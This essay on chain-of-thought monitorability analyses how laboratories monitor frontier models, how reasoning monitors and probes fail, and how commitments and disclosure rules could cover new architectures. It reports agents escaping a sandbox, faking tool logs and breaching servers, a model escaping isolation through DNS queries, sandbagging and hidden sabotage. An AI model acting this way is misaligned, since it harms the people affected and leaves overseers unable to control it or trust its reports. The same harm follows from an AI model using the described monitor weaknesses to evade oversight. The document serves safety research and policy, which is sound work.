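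Yet OpenAI's guidelines keep the chain of thought away from automated graders, because grading it could teach models to disguise their reasoning. The graders see only actions and outputs, which usually reveal less, and training rewards any cheating they miss. OpenAI accepts these drawbacks so that its monitors can keep reading honest text, but that benefit shrinks as the text reveals less.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz doubts whether the guidelines would be enough but thinks fully implementing them would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it was. Much would depend on the evidence a laboratory accepted for each claim, because some evidence relies on the chain of thought without appearing to.

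### Evidence that only looks independent

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three sources of evidence: fixed tests of known failures, observation of models in training and use, and AI agents that try to provoke misconduct. Many of the fixed tests judge what a model did, such as whether it bypassed a refusal, so they remain informative even when the model's reasoning is not. Observation is more vulnerable because OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning when deciding whether to flag a case.

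During reinforcement learning, OpenAI tracks these flags from step to step and uses them to help decide whether to continue or modify a run. A model might misbehave in 100 of every 10,000 attempts throughout its training. If the monitor catches 80 of them at first and 40 later, because the reasoning has become less revealing, the number of flags halves. The model would then appear to be behaving better, even though it misbehaved just as often.

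OpenAI could correct for this by testing the monitor on violations it already knows about. If the monitor catches 40% of those and correctly flags 40 cases in actual use, it has probably missed another 60. The known violations would have to come from the current model, since an older model's reasoning might be easier to read.

Even when a test judges a model's actions, testers rely on its reasoning for signs that it recognised the test. OpenAI was somewhat surprised to find that models that often reason about how a test works respect warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look worse as well as better, so a score is hard to correct without knowing what the model thought was going on.

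Apollo Research's ongoing assessment at OpenAI has the same dependence. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers, whether strong tests provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable. Finding no attempts during internal use would mean little unless Apollo also showed that it could have detected them.

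### Anthropic's argument about undetected sabotage

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks the most important argument in the company's risk reports at present is that models still lack the covert abilities needed to carry out sophisticated sabotage without auditors or monitors catching them. He adds that this argument depends heavily on the chain of thought, because current models struggle to do anything so difficult without discussing the details in writing, and they are still not very good at controlling what they write.

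The top claim here is that the risk of serious sabotage is acceptably low. For the argument to support it, four things have to be true:

- serious sabotage is too difficult for the model to plan without writing;
- the model cannot keep signs of the plan out of its writing;
- monitors or auditors cover the places where the model works;
- someone acts on what they find before the damage is done.

The first two premises are about readable reasoning, and a laboratory can support them with tests of no-CoT capability and CoT controllability. Schulz uses nearly the same pair in his two-part safety case. The other two are about the laboratory's operations, and it would support them with lists of the systems its monitors cover and records of how quickly staff responded.

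Monitoring also shows signs of weakening at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 was far better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 at completing SHADE-Arena's secret side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic had also accidentally exposed some of Opus 4.6's chains of thought to the reward function, which makes it less certain that the model's reasoning is candid.

One reader asked Hubinger how the argument could still be valid when both Anthropic and OpenAI had evidently failed to catch serious misconduct by their models. The Hugging Face incident counts against the argument, but mainly against its premise about coverage. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the company had not switched on its misalignment monitors in the evaluation where the attack began, so the model would not have needed any skill at hiding its plans there.

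If OpenAI made the same argument for Astra, the first two premises would be much weaker than for Sol. The conclusion might still hold for sabotage that requires a visible act, because monitors with access to Astra's actions caught nearly all of it in tests. But OpenAI would then be relying on a different argument and would have to show how well action monitoring works without the text.

### When two monitors miss the same case

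In 2024, Anthropic wrote that a safety case should be a clear and checkable argument that ideally bounds the probability of catastrophe. A bound on the probability of undetected sabotage depends on how often the monitors fail together, as well as how often each fails alone.

Suppose one monitor reads the reasoning and misses a share *a* of cases, while another watches actions and misses a share *b*. Either can raise an alarm. If their failures are independent, both miss a share *a* × *b* of cases. If they tend to fail on the same cases, the share both miss can be as high as the smaller of *a* and *b*. The figures below are invented.

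| Reasoning monitor misses | Action monitor misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 2% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% |

Out of 1,000 sabotage attempts, the number that escape both monitors rises from 20 to 100 if the monitors' failures are independent, and from 100 to 200 if the failures coincide as much as possible. In the second row's worst case, the reasoning monitor no longer catches anything that the action monitor misses.

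To find out where its system lies between these extremes, a laboratory has to measure how often the action monitor fails on the cases that the reasoning monitor missed. It cannot calculate this rate from the separate averages for each monitor. If the rate were 30% in both rows, the combined miss rate would rise from 3% to 15%.

The monitors will probably miss some of the same things, because they may come from the same family of models and share its blind spots. A plausible excuse can also get past both, much as Astra's talk of a small, permitted test got past a monitor that saw everything.

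OpenAI's own monitoring system is arranged differently from this example. The system, which the company described on 29 October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), passes suspicious cases through a series of stages. Diario TI describes them as follows:

1. Activation probes, which are small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in the model's internal states, screen the traffic. OpenAI also forwards a random 5% of the traffic they do not flag.
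2. A reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, its chain of thought and its use of tools.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs the case. It can read the agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment.
4. In sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

This arrangement saves money because the expensive investigators see only a few cases. But a case missed at one stage doesn't reach the next. If the probes miss 10% of cases and the reviewer misses 20% of what it receives, the two together catch 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. The random sample recovers another 0.4 percentage points. If less revealing reasoning raised the reviewer's misses to 50%, the two stages would catch only about 45%. A reader of a safety case should therefore check whether each layer can raise an alarm alone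 before counting it as a separate chance to catch misconduct.

Some of the most sensitive traffic skips the first stage. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, go straight to the reviewer. The probes therefore can't screen out anything the reviewer should see, but the first check on this traffic is a model that reads the chain of thought. A decline in readability would weaken that check, though the reviewer would still see tool use.

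### What the reasoning added after the Hugging Face break-in

The July incident gives some idea of what investigators would lose. The agents, which ran on an internal research model, were in a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. Diario TI reports that they got past the controls isolating them from the internet and coordinated through a message board they improvised in a package manager. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

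The investigators from METR and Redwood Research relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less at stealing the answers. A server log can show which machines an agent entered, but it seldom shows the agent's motive, which a laboratory needs to know if it wants to change the training that produced the behaviour.

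Investigators could also compare the reasoning with the records of tool use, some of which the agents had faked. It is unclear how much the investigators could have worked out without the chains of thought, since the agents' messages to one another were also readable. If future agents exchanged internal states instead, investigators could lose both the readable reasoning and the readable messages.

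None of this shows that CoT monitoring would have prevented the attack. OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour with its current monitors on. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, though OpenAI ran the test itself and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has appeared.

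The replay also used the reasoning of the model that carried out the attack, and that reasoning may have been easier to read than Astra's. OpenAI could repeat the replay without the chains of thought and report how much later the alert came. A delay of a few minutes would suggest that actions and internal states are enough to detect an incident like this one. If the alert never came, the company would know that its layers' apparent success depended on the chains of thought.

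### Three possible replacements

**Action monitoring** is the most developed alternative. It works well when misconduct requires a conspicuous step, such as disabling a monitoring process. In September, OpenAI's monitors took 15 minutes to detect a model using DNS queries, which normally look up internet addresses, to get out of an isolated environment. A person began reviewing the case three minutes later, according to Diario TI.

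Other results are mixed. GPT-5.5, used as a sabotage monitor, caught nearly every case when given both reasoning and actions but little more than half when given actions alone, whereas the monitor in the UK institute's simulation did better without the reasoning. Monitoring only actions is therefore sometimes better, but a laboratory cannot assume this without testing its own models. Action monitoring also gives less warning, because it has nothing to detect until the model acts, and it offers little help against sandbagging.

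**Activation monitoring** reads the model's internal numerical states as it works. A simple probe is a classifier that computes

score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the list of numbers in the model's internal state, *w* and *b* are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. A score above a chosen threshold raises a flag. The method does not require the model to write anything, which makes it attractive for designs that reason internally.

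OpenAI already uses activation classifiers on every token its monitored models produce. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing used to run the models. OpenAI is still evaluating whether the classifiers can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it sends a random 5% of unflagged traffic to the reviewer.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also built systems in which probes screen traffic and pass suspicious cases to a language model. *AI safety at the frontier*, in its paper highlights of January 2026, reports that Anthropic's probes look for requests involving chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological weapons, while Google DeepMind's look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic's system did well against deliberate attacks. In Google DeepMind's tests, known tricks for bypassing safeguards still worked more than 1% of the time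 against every method. Both systems look for misuse by people. Neither project tested whether a model could learn to evade the probes during reinforcement learning, a result that a safety case about misaligned models would need.

Probes may also depend on readable reasoning for their training. A probe learns from labeled examples, and if the labels come from reading chains of thought, the probe may miss whatever the readers missed. Chains of thought and probes may also become less informative together. When Anwar and colleagues trained models to write more informative reasoning, a simple classifier on the models' internal states improved too. This could help a laboratory that wants to combine the methods, but it is a reason not to multiply their miss rates as if they were independent.

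**Interpretability** aims to give a fuller account of what a model is computing than a probe's single score. It might reveal a hidden aim nobody had thought to look for, which is also one of the main reasons to read a chain of thought. But *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough* warns that finding something interpretable inside a model does not show that interpretability improves safety more than simpler checks on behaviour would. Automated auditing experiments support this warning. When researchers planted hidden behaviours in models and set an AI agent to find them, tools for looking inside the model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that studied the model from outside.

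Pachocki hopes to combine approaches. He would like to train monitors with direct access to a model's internals, and he thinks that better understanding of how training objectives interact could make the chain of thought easier to monitor. OpenAI is working on both. He still expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how much confidence people have in monitoring, which suggests he doesn't think a replacement is ready.

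### What a laboratory would have to show

A laboratory that wanted to rely on one of these methods instead of readable reasoning would have to test it on the model it intends to use, and show that:

- it catches at least as many cases as the reasoning monitor did before its decline, on the same tasks and at the same rate of false alarms;
- it does so without access to the chain of thought, including through labels that someone produced by reading it;
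- it catches cases that the other monitors miss;
- it detects kinds of misconduct that were not among its training examples;
- it still works after further reinforcement learning, and on a model that is trying to evade it;
- it raises the alarm early enough for someone to prevent the harm.

How good the replacement has to be depends on how often it misses the same cases as the other monitors. In the earlier example, the combined miss rate rose from 2% to 10% when the reasoning monitor got worse. A third monitor that missed 20% of cases would bring it back to 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2% if all three failed independently. A laboratory that knew nothing about the overlap would need a third monitor that missed no more than 10% on its own, even to restore the original worst case of 10%.

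On current evidence, a laboratory could reasonably rely on action monitoring to catch sabotage that requires a visible step, if containment leaves staff time to respond. It could not yet rely on action monitoring to catch sandbagging, which OpenAI's general monitor almost always missed even when it could read the model's reasoning.

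## Who can check a laboratory's claim, and what they need to see

Most of the evidence about readable reasoning in leading models comes from the companies that build them. OpenAI chose most of Astra's tests, ran them and decided how much to say about the model's architecture. To check OpenAI's claims, an outsider needs material that companies usually keep private.

### Evidence for each kind of commitment

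| Commitment | What an outsider needs | What is public today |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A description of the design, or a depth figure and the method behind it, including for models used only inside the company | Depths of some open models; Pachocki's comparison of Astra with GPT-4 |
| Process | What the graders read, how the training code calculated rewards, and where the training text came from | Companies' accounts of their own mistakes |
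| Outcome | Unredacted test results, and raw reasoning on which to repeat the tests | Scores in system cards; part of OpenAI's test suite |
| Disclosure | The promised report, and a list of what the company left out | The report |

Readers can check only part of a disclosure commitment. They can see whether a company published its report, but not whether it ran another test and omitted the result. A description of the released model may not be enough to check an architecture commitment, because it may not cover a prototype that loops ten times as often, or the same model running with more loops inside the company.

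### What three laboratories report

Jacob Davies and Oliver Guest presented *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2026. They asked developers to give qualified outsiders access to raw chains of thought and to report four indicators:

- **Naturalness:** can a person read the reasoning?
- **Faithfulness:** does the text reflect the computation that produced the answer?
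- **Detection:** what share of harmful behaviour escapes the monitoring system?
- **Uplift:** how much better does a monitor do with the chain of thought than with actions alone?

Measuring faithfulness takes several tests. Hints like those in OpenAI's suite can reveal when a model wrote its justification after it had already reached an answer. The text may also only support computation that happens inside the model, so testers alter the reasoning and see whether the answers get worse. To check whether the text contains a code, testers paraphrase it. If performance drops even though the meaning is the same, the original wording carried hidden information.

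Davies and Bearman (2026) updated the study in November, after Astra's release. They made access to chains of thought a separate indicator, bringing the number of indicators to five, and included details of the model's architecture in it. They made these changes because a model might keep writing out its reasoning after it no longer needed to, which could give people a false sense of security.

Davies and Bearman audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October. All three companies receive full marks for uplift and partial marks for the other four indicators. Davies and Bearman say that at least one company has reported each indicator, which is true only if partial reports count. The companies also use different tests and definitions, so a reader cannot rank their models. Google DeepMind, for example, rates readability on the study's recommended 0-to-4 scale,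 but publishes its work on faithfulness mainly in separate research papers.

Davies and Bearman also rated 21 possible disclosures from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including how well a third party could verify them without trusting the developer. Access to raw reasoning scored 5 for verifiability. Uplift, the result companies are most open about, scored 2, the lowest of any measure the researchers selected. The ratings are their own judgments, though they consulted about ten specialists.

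Training pressure on the chain of thought scored 1. Davies and Bearman call it the best-documented cause of obfuscated reasoning but leave it out of their five indicators, partly because outsiders cannot verify it. Someone with all five indicators could see a model's reasoning become less informative but not know whether its developer had broken a process commitment.

OpenAI had to report that Astra was less monitorable, but still released it. In October, Google DeepMind said that its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, was harder to monitor than earlier ones, but that its reasoning was still legible and informative.

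### Checking a figure without seeing the design

In its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (10 September 2026), Redwood Research asks companies for more than test scores. The proposal covers every general-purpose model that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that only the company's researchers use. Redwood includes prototypes because outsiders need to learn how new designs affect monitoring while research on them is still under way, and because a company can abandon a bad design more easily at that stage.

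For these models, companies would report opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation without a readable step, and have an outside evaluator verify it. They would give the greatest depth among models in significant use and the depth of models that their staff use widely. They would also say whether their agents exchange internal states or store memories in that form, because the depth figure may not reflect such communication.

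Redwood also asks companies to share their evidence about monitorability, perhaps every six months and whenever a new design greatly increases depth. Independent experts would see the unredacted results, check that the company had described them accurately and run their own experiments. These should include attempts to make the model evade its monitors, first with a simple instruction, then with an optimised prompt and finally with extra training, because without training the model might underperform on purpose.

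Finally, each company would publish a policy stating which architectures could threaten monitorability, what evidence would show that such an architecture is harmless, and how the company weighs monitorability against performance. Redwood would also like to know roughly what share of research computing and staff goes into these architectures.

The evaluator would not necessarily have to see the architecture. Redwood suggests that interviews with employees, plus a way for employees to report false claims to the evaluator, could be sufficient. It does not give a detailed procedure, but one might work as follows:

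1. The company publishes its method for calculating depth and applies it to an open model, so that anyone can check the calculation.
2. Its engineers apply the method to the secret models and report each result as a multiple of the open model's depth, for example 1.8.
3. The evaluator chooses several engineers and asks each of them separately whether the figure is right, whether it assumes the largest number of loops in use, and whether the company has left out any deeper model.
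4. Everyone who knows the designs sees the published figure and has a protected way to dispute it.

The engineers' answers would not reveal which layers repeat or how the company trained them. The interviews rely on several people knowing the truth. If each engineer independently had a 30% chance of exposing a false figure, five interviews would expose it with a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If only two people knew the full design, the probability would fall to 51%, and pressure from a shared manager could lower it further.

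Interviews are a good way to check claims about architecture because the people who design a model know how deep it is. They would be much less useful for finding accidental grading of the chain of thought, because the companies' own staff didn't notice it when it happened. An evaluator needs the training records to check a process commitment.

Redwood offers another measure for companies that do not want to report depth. An evaluator could compare a new design's effect on capability without written reasoning (no-CoT capability) with its effect on overall capability, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Suppose earlier models gained 8 points without written reasoning for every 10 points they gained overall. A new design that gained 15 points for every 10 would probably be doing more of its reasoning internally.

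Pachocki's comparison of Astra with GPT-4 resembles the figure Redwood wants, but it covers only current frontier models, and no outsider has verified it.

### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring a report when a new architecture makes a model harder to monitor. Under the safety chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a company that has signed the code sends the European Commission's AI Office a model report when it puts one of its most advanced models on the European market. The report outlines the model's architecture and explains how it differs from the company's earlier models. It also covers novel architectures that materially improve efficiency or capability, and information about how well safeguards work. The code's example of such information is that people find the model's chain of thought less legible.

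A model like Astra would appear to meet both conditions, so the filing that Constantin described would include more than test scores. The public might see little of it, because the code asks companies to publish a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and lets them remove sensitive commercial information. A prototype that never reaches the market might not need a report.

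Monitorability can also decline after a company files its report. OpenAI says it will update a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting a model's risks has been "materially undermined". A loss of readable reasoning could meet that test if the company had relied on CoT monitoring to accept the risks. OpenAI also decides every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report, but considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. A model could become harder to monitor without becoming more capable, so the six-month check might miss the decline.

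California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or substantially modify one. The report must include a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law doesn't specifically require developers to report a change of architecture or a loss of readable reasoning. A company that relied on chain-of-thought monitoring in its assessment would have good reason to mention that the monitoring had weakened, but the law lets it redact trade secrets.

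The company sends California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments for models in internal use, normally every three months. The state exempts these summaries from its public records law, so officials might learn about a prototype with less readable reasoning without the public finding out.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke it, such as those in which OpenAI told Astra to misbehave. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A laboratory could lose much of its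 ability to read a model's reasoning without any such incident.

Two other parts of SB 53 could support Redwood's method. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a false depth figure could be illegal if a company used it to argue that such a risk was low. The law also protects staff who work on these risks when they report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or people with authority inside the company. This protection does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR, so a company adopting Redwood's proposal would need contracts that protect staff who speak to them.

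Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. Their value for readable reasoning will depend on what the auditors examine. If a company's safety framework sets no standard for monitorability, auditors checking whether the company follows that framework could find full compliance even as monitorability fell.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Companies have voluntarily granted access that goes further than these laws in some ways. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring independent evaluators into their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. Dangerous behaviour can arise much earlier, while the company is training the model or using it internally, as it did in the Hugging Face incident. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, such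 as whether its monitors cover every use of the model.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence". But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the negotiations over publication, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what was published. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

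An earlier pilot at OpenAI restricted what outside evaluators could publish. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but agreed to publish only a broad summary. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions.

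The later agreements are better. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest tier need approval to publish. In November, OpenAI signed its agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these agreements, which places six people inside OpenAI for four months.

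| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Most systems available to the company's risk assessors | Selected models, training data, records of training interventions and monitoring systems |
| Main limits | No architecture, customer data or legally privileged information | Pre-approved staff; no internal chat |
| Company's power over the report | No veto on findings; narrow redactions | Redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
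| Evaluator's right of reply | Can publicly question redactions | Can explain how redactions and other limits affect its conclusions |

OpenAI's rules on staff interviews are a problem for a method like Redwood's. According to terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless it establishes the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If an engineer disputed a depth figure, Apollo might therefore need OpenAI to confirm the objection before publishing it. If OpenAI refuses to attest to a finding, Apollo may disclose the refusal, which prevents a complete cover-up.

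Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, also objects that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem able to speak to employees at all. In the same report, OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

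Anthropic has been more willing to let employees share what they know. It encourages them to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. A separate agreement about Claude's cybersecurity incidents allowed employees to share confidential information with METR. But the ban on sharing architecture covers the information an evaluator would most need to check a commitment about architecture.

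OpenAI may give assessors source code and model checkpoints if their work requires them, but none of the four assignments that ITPro describes is specifically about architecture. The closest is Apollo's work on whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable, which could help outsiders judge an outcome commitment.

Both companies choose their own evaluators, which gives the evaluators a reason to stay on good terms with them. But an evaluator with private access can still publicly reject a company's argument, as METR did on the risks of automated research. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, evaluators who had seen non-public material concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case that the risk was very low.

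### Trade secrets and the spread of techniques

The companies object to wider access mainly because evaluators could take valuable information to rivals. This concern is reasonable, because the same few organisations assess several competing companies. The Indian Express reports that the companies discussed having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at another laboratory at the same time. Anthropic withholds its architecture because of this concern, though it says it would generally seek to share such details when they are highly relevant to a risk assessment.

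Companies can reduce this danger without excluding evaluators. METR keeps its team at Anthropic separate, so even METR researchers working with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

Competitors could train their own models on raw reasoning, which may also contain dangerous information that the original model leaves out of its answer. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving access only to qualified third parties, such as governments and accredited researchers. Companies have already shared raw chains of thought with METR in a pilot risk assessment, and Google DeepMind says it may do so when an evaluator has a specific need.

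Disclosure could also spread the techniques that make models harder to monitor. A detailed account of how to loop a large model successfully would help other developers build one, perhaps with many more loops. This is a good argument against publishing the full design, but a weaker one against publishing a depth figure, because researchers had already described the basic technique in detail and a figure such as 1.8 gives little help with the engineering. Rivals might still learn from the figure that a leading company had found looping worthwhile, but in Astra's case they could already have inferred that from the news report.

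Redwood Research accepts that its proposal would reveal some intellectual property and argues that the public interest justifies this. Companies would reveal the least if they gave evaluators only the details needed to confirm a depth figure. Anthropic, for example, could keep its architecture confidential and still let METR ask its engineers how many times deeper its models are than a named open model.

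## How to word a commitment so that it covers new architectures

A verified depth figure changes little unless a laboratory has promised to act on it. Before drafting such a promise, a laboratory must decide whether it should make one about readable reasoning, and people who work on AI safety disagree about that.

### Is readable reasoning worth a promise?

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thinks the effort to protect the chain of thought has been worthwhile, but he considers the chain of thought a fundamentally unsound basis for safety. He can imagine few worse strategies than coordinating the whole industry around something so brittle. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replies that researchers, many of them at OpenAI, have worked out how to measure how far anyone can rely on it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind calls the chain of thought the best tool now available for safety and interpretability,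 and rejects the view that other interpretability methods will make up for its loss.

Events have supported Achiam's claim that readable reasoning is brittle. In March 2026 OpenAI found it reassuring that its models had poor control over their reasoning, but six months later Astra had a great deal of control. OpenAI's tests did detect the change before it released Astra, as Shavit would expect. A company can reasonably use a tool that is becoming less reliable if it keeps testing the tool and has decided in advance when to stop relying on it.

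Whether another method can replace reading a model's reasoning depends on the misconduct. Monitoring the model's actions is largely enough to catch sabotage that requires a visible act. It can't replace readable reasoning for establishing a motive, as investigators had to do after the Hugging Face break-in. A promise to keep reasoning readable would do little about sandbagging, because Astra's reasoning was readable in the sandbagging tests and still revealed little.

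An OpenAI employee who writes under the name roon agrees with Achiam that the chain of thought will eventually fail, and says laboratories must preserve monitorability itself. He expects monitors that read internal states to be at least as good as those that read the chain of thought within a year. Ryan Greenblatt doubts this, and warns that such monitors might overtake the chain of thought only because the chain of thought had lost its value. Roon's distinction between monitorability and the chain of thought is still useful for drafting, because someone who shares Achiam's doubts could support a promise to preserve monitorability that treats readable text as one way to fulfill it.

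### Hubinger's outcome rule

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who co-wrote the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, has proposed a promise of this kind. A laboratory would use a model internally only if the model could not complete sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it, even when testers pushed it to succeed. The monitor could use any interpretability techniques that the laboratory uses in practice.

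The tests would resemble SHADE-Arena's secret side tasks, with a monitor about as capable as the model. Testers would measure whether the model could fool the monitor, regardless of whether the model would do so by default.

Hubinger does not specify an architecture because he thinks latent reasoning and training on the chain of thought are harmful almost entirely to the extent that they help a model hide sabotage. Some defenders of these techniques argue that they would not have this effect, because supervising the reasoning might lead models to write out more of it, or because interpretability will let people read internal states. Hubinger replies that if either claim is true, the laboratory should be able to show it in the tests. A laboratory that failed the tests could improve its monitors or go back to its earlier design. The rule would also restrict a standard transformer whose chain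 of thought had stopped revealing sabotage.

Schulz is similarly flexible about method. Under his safety case, a separate AI system may recover readable reasoning from a model that writes none, and models may use latent reasoning on harmless tasks.

To apply Hubinger's rule, a laboratory needs a number, such as the share of attempts in which the model completes the sabotage and escapes detection. If a model completes 60% of the tasks and the monitor misses 5% of those successes, the share is 0.6 × 0.05 = 3%. If the next model completes 80% and the monitor still misses 5%, the share rises to 4%, although the second model is no harder to monitor. The rule therefore requires monitoring to improve as models become more capable. For this reason, one person who welcomed the proposal described it as partly a cap on capability.

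Hubinger thinks the hardest part to specify is how much testers should push the model to evade the monitor. He would begin by training the model to complete the sabotage tasks without alerting the monitor, and he expects current models would still fail. He thinks training directly against the monitor is probably too strict in the long run, and would prefer testers to apply about as much pressure to evade monitors as the model received in its real training. But a laboratory can match that pressure only if it knows how much the model received, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have graded chains of thought without noticing at the time.

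The choice of monitor could also decide the result, since the monitor OpenAI built for its sabotage test did better against Astra than the company's working system did. Hubinger refers to tools used in practice, which suggests counting the working system, but a laboratory under pressure to release a model might prefer to count the test monitor.

He does not expect a full ban at first. Laboratories could start with a joint statement, a call for legislation or a related transparency measure.

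### The case for limiting the architecture too

A commenter in the same discussion tentatively preferred Hubinger's rule to no commitment, but argued for adding a promise not to train models that reason at length in internal states. The commenter gave three main reasons.

Rejecting a finished model is hard because by then many people have spent months on it and have strong incentives to ship it. With every new model, they would argue about how hard the testers should have pushed and whether the test resembled real use. Repeating a training run with an older design is extremely expensive, so the commenter expects laboratories to settle for half-measures, such as a little extra training to "fix" monitorability.

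OpenAI's record only partly supports this. It released GPT-6 Astra after measuring a substantial fall in monitorability, but a few weeks later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. So a laboratory can withhold a finished model, at least when it has already seen the model misbehave.

The second reason is that tests cover only a few kinds of misconduct that people already know to look for. A chain of thought can reveal something nobody thought to test for, so a good score on sabotage tasks may overstate how much overseers can see.

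The third concerns timing, because a new architecture might have little immediate effect but make models improve faster at reasoning without writing. Suppose a standard design and a looped design both start with a no-CoT time horizon of 4 minutes, and the horizon doubles with each generation of standard models but triples with each generation of looped ones.

| Generation | Standard design | Looped design |
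|---|---|---|
| First | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Second | 8 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Third | 16 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Fourth | 32 minutes | 108 minutes |

These figures are invented, but real estimates are so uncertain that researchers might not be able to tell the designs apart until the fourth generation. By then the laboratory may have built too much around looping to give it up. It would also have only the figures in the right-hand column unless it kept training standard models for comparison.

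The commenter mentions that some people also argue that latent reasoning may make scheming more likely. Scheming means pursuing a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate. Hubinger's rule does not address this possibility, because it tests only whether a model could hide sabotage.

Hubinger answered that it is easier to remove a new technique from the next training run once there is clear evidence that it harms monitoring. The commenter agreed that evidence helps but doubted that anyone could always get it before training the model. He or she concluded that the best time to act is now, before laboratories invest heavily in these designs.

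Astra shows a problem with Hubinger's answer. OpenAI had clear evidence that monitorability had fallen, but it attributed the fall to causes other than architecture. Evidence makes a technique easier to withdraw only if it shows that the technique was the cause. A laboratory could get such evidence by training pairs of small models at several sizes, one with the new design and one without. If the gap in monitorability widened with size, the laboratory would have a warning before the expensive training run.

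The commenter also suggested that laboratories commit to disclosing how monitorable their internal models are, with a third party checking the methods and the unredacted results. Since no release would depend on a score, laboratories could include tests too experimental to serve as release criteria. Redwood Research describes several such tests. In an auditing game, researchers train a fault into a model, and auditors try to explain what the model does wrong, what motivates it, which situations bring it out and what training caused it. Researchers could also take a real case of misconduct by a deployed model and look for the largest planning step missing from its written reasoning.

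### Testing the wordings on three designs

A promise not to build looped transformers would miss the full-bandwidth transformer, which runs each layer once per token but carries its internal state forward to the next token. One proposal would instead prohibit designs with unlimited serial depth, because that property has an exact mathematical definition. This would cover the full-bandwidth transformer, but it would permit a model that loops a thousand times, because that model's depth is still limited. A cap on opaque serial depth would cover both designs.

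The invented 100-layer model from the earlier example has a depth of about 8,600 in its standard form. Suppose a laboratory promises never to exceed a cap of twice that figure, or 17,200.

- A modest loop, which runs half the layers three times, has a depth of 17,200 and is just within the cap. A fourth pass would raise it to 21,500 and break the promise.
- A model that reasons fully in internal states over 1,000 tokens could reach 8.6 million, or 500 times the cap.
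- An ordinary transformer that predicts text better, and so needs to write less, still has a depth of 8,600.

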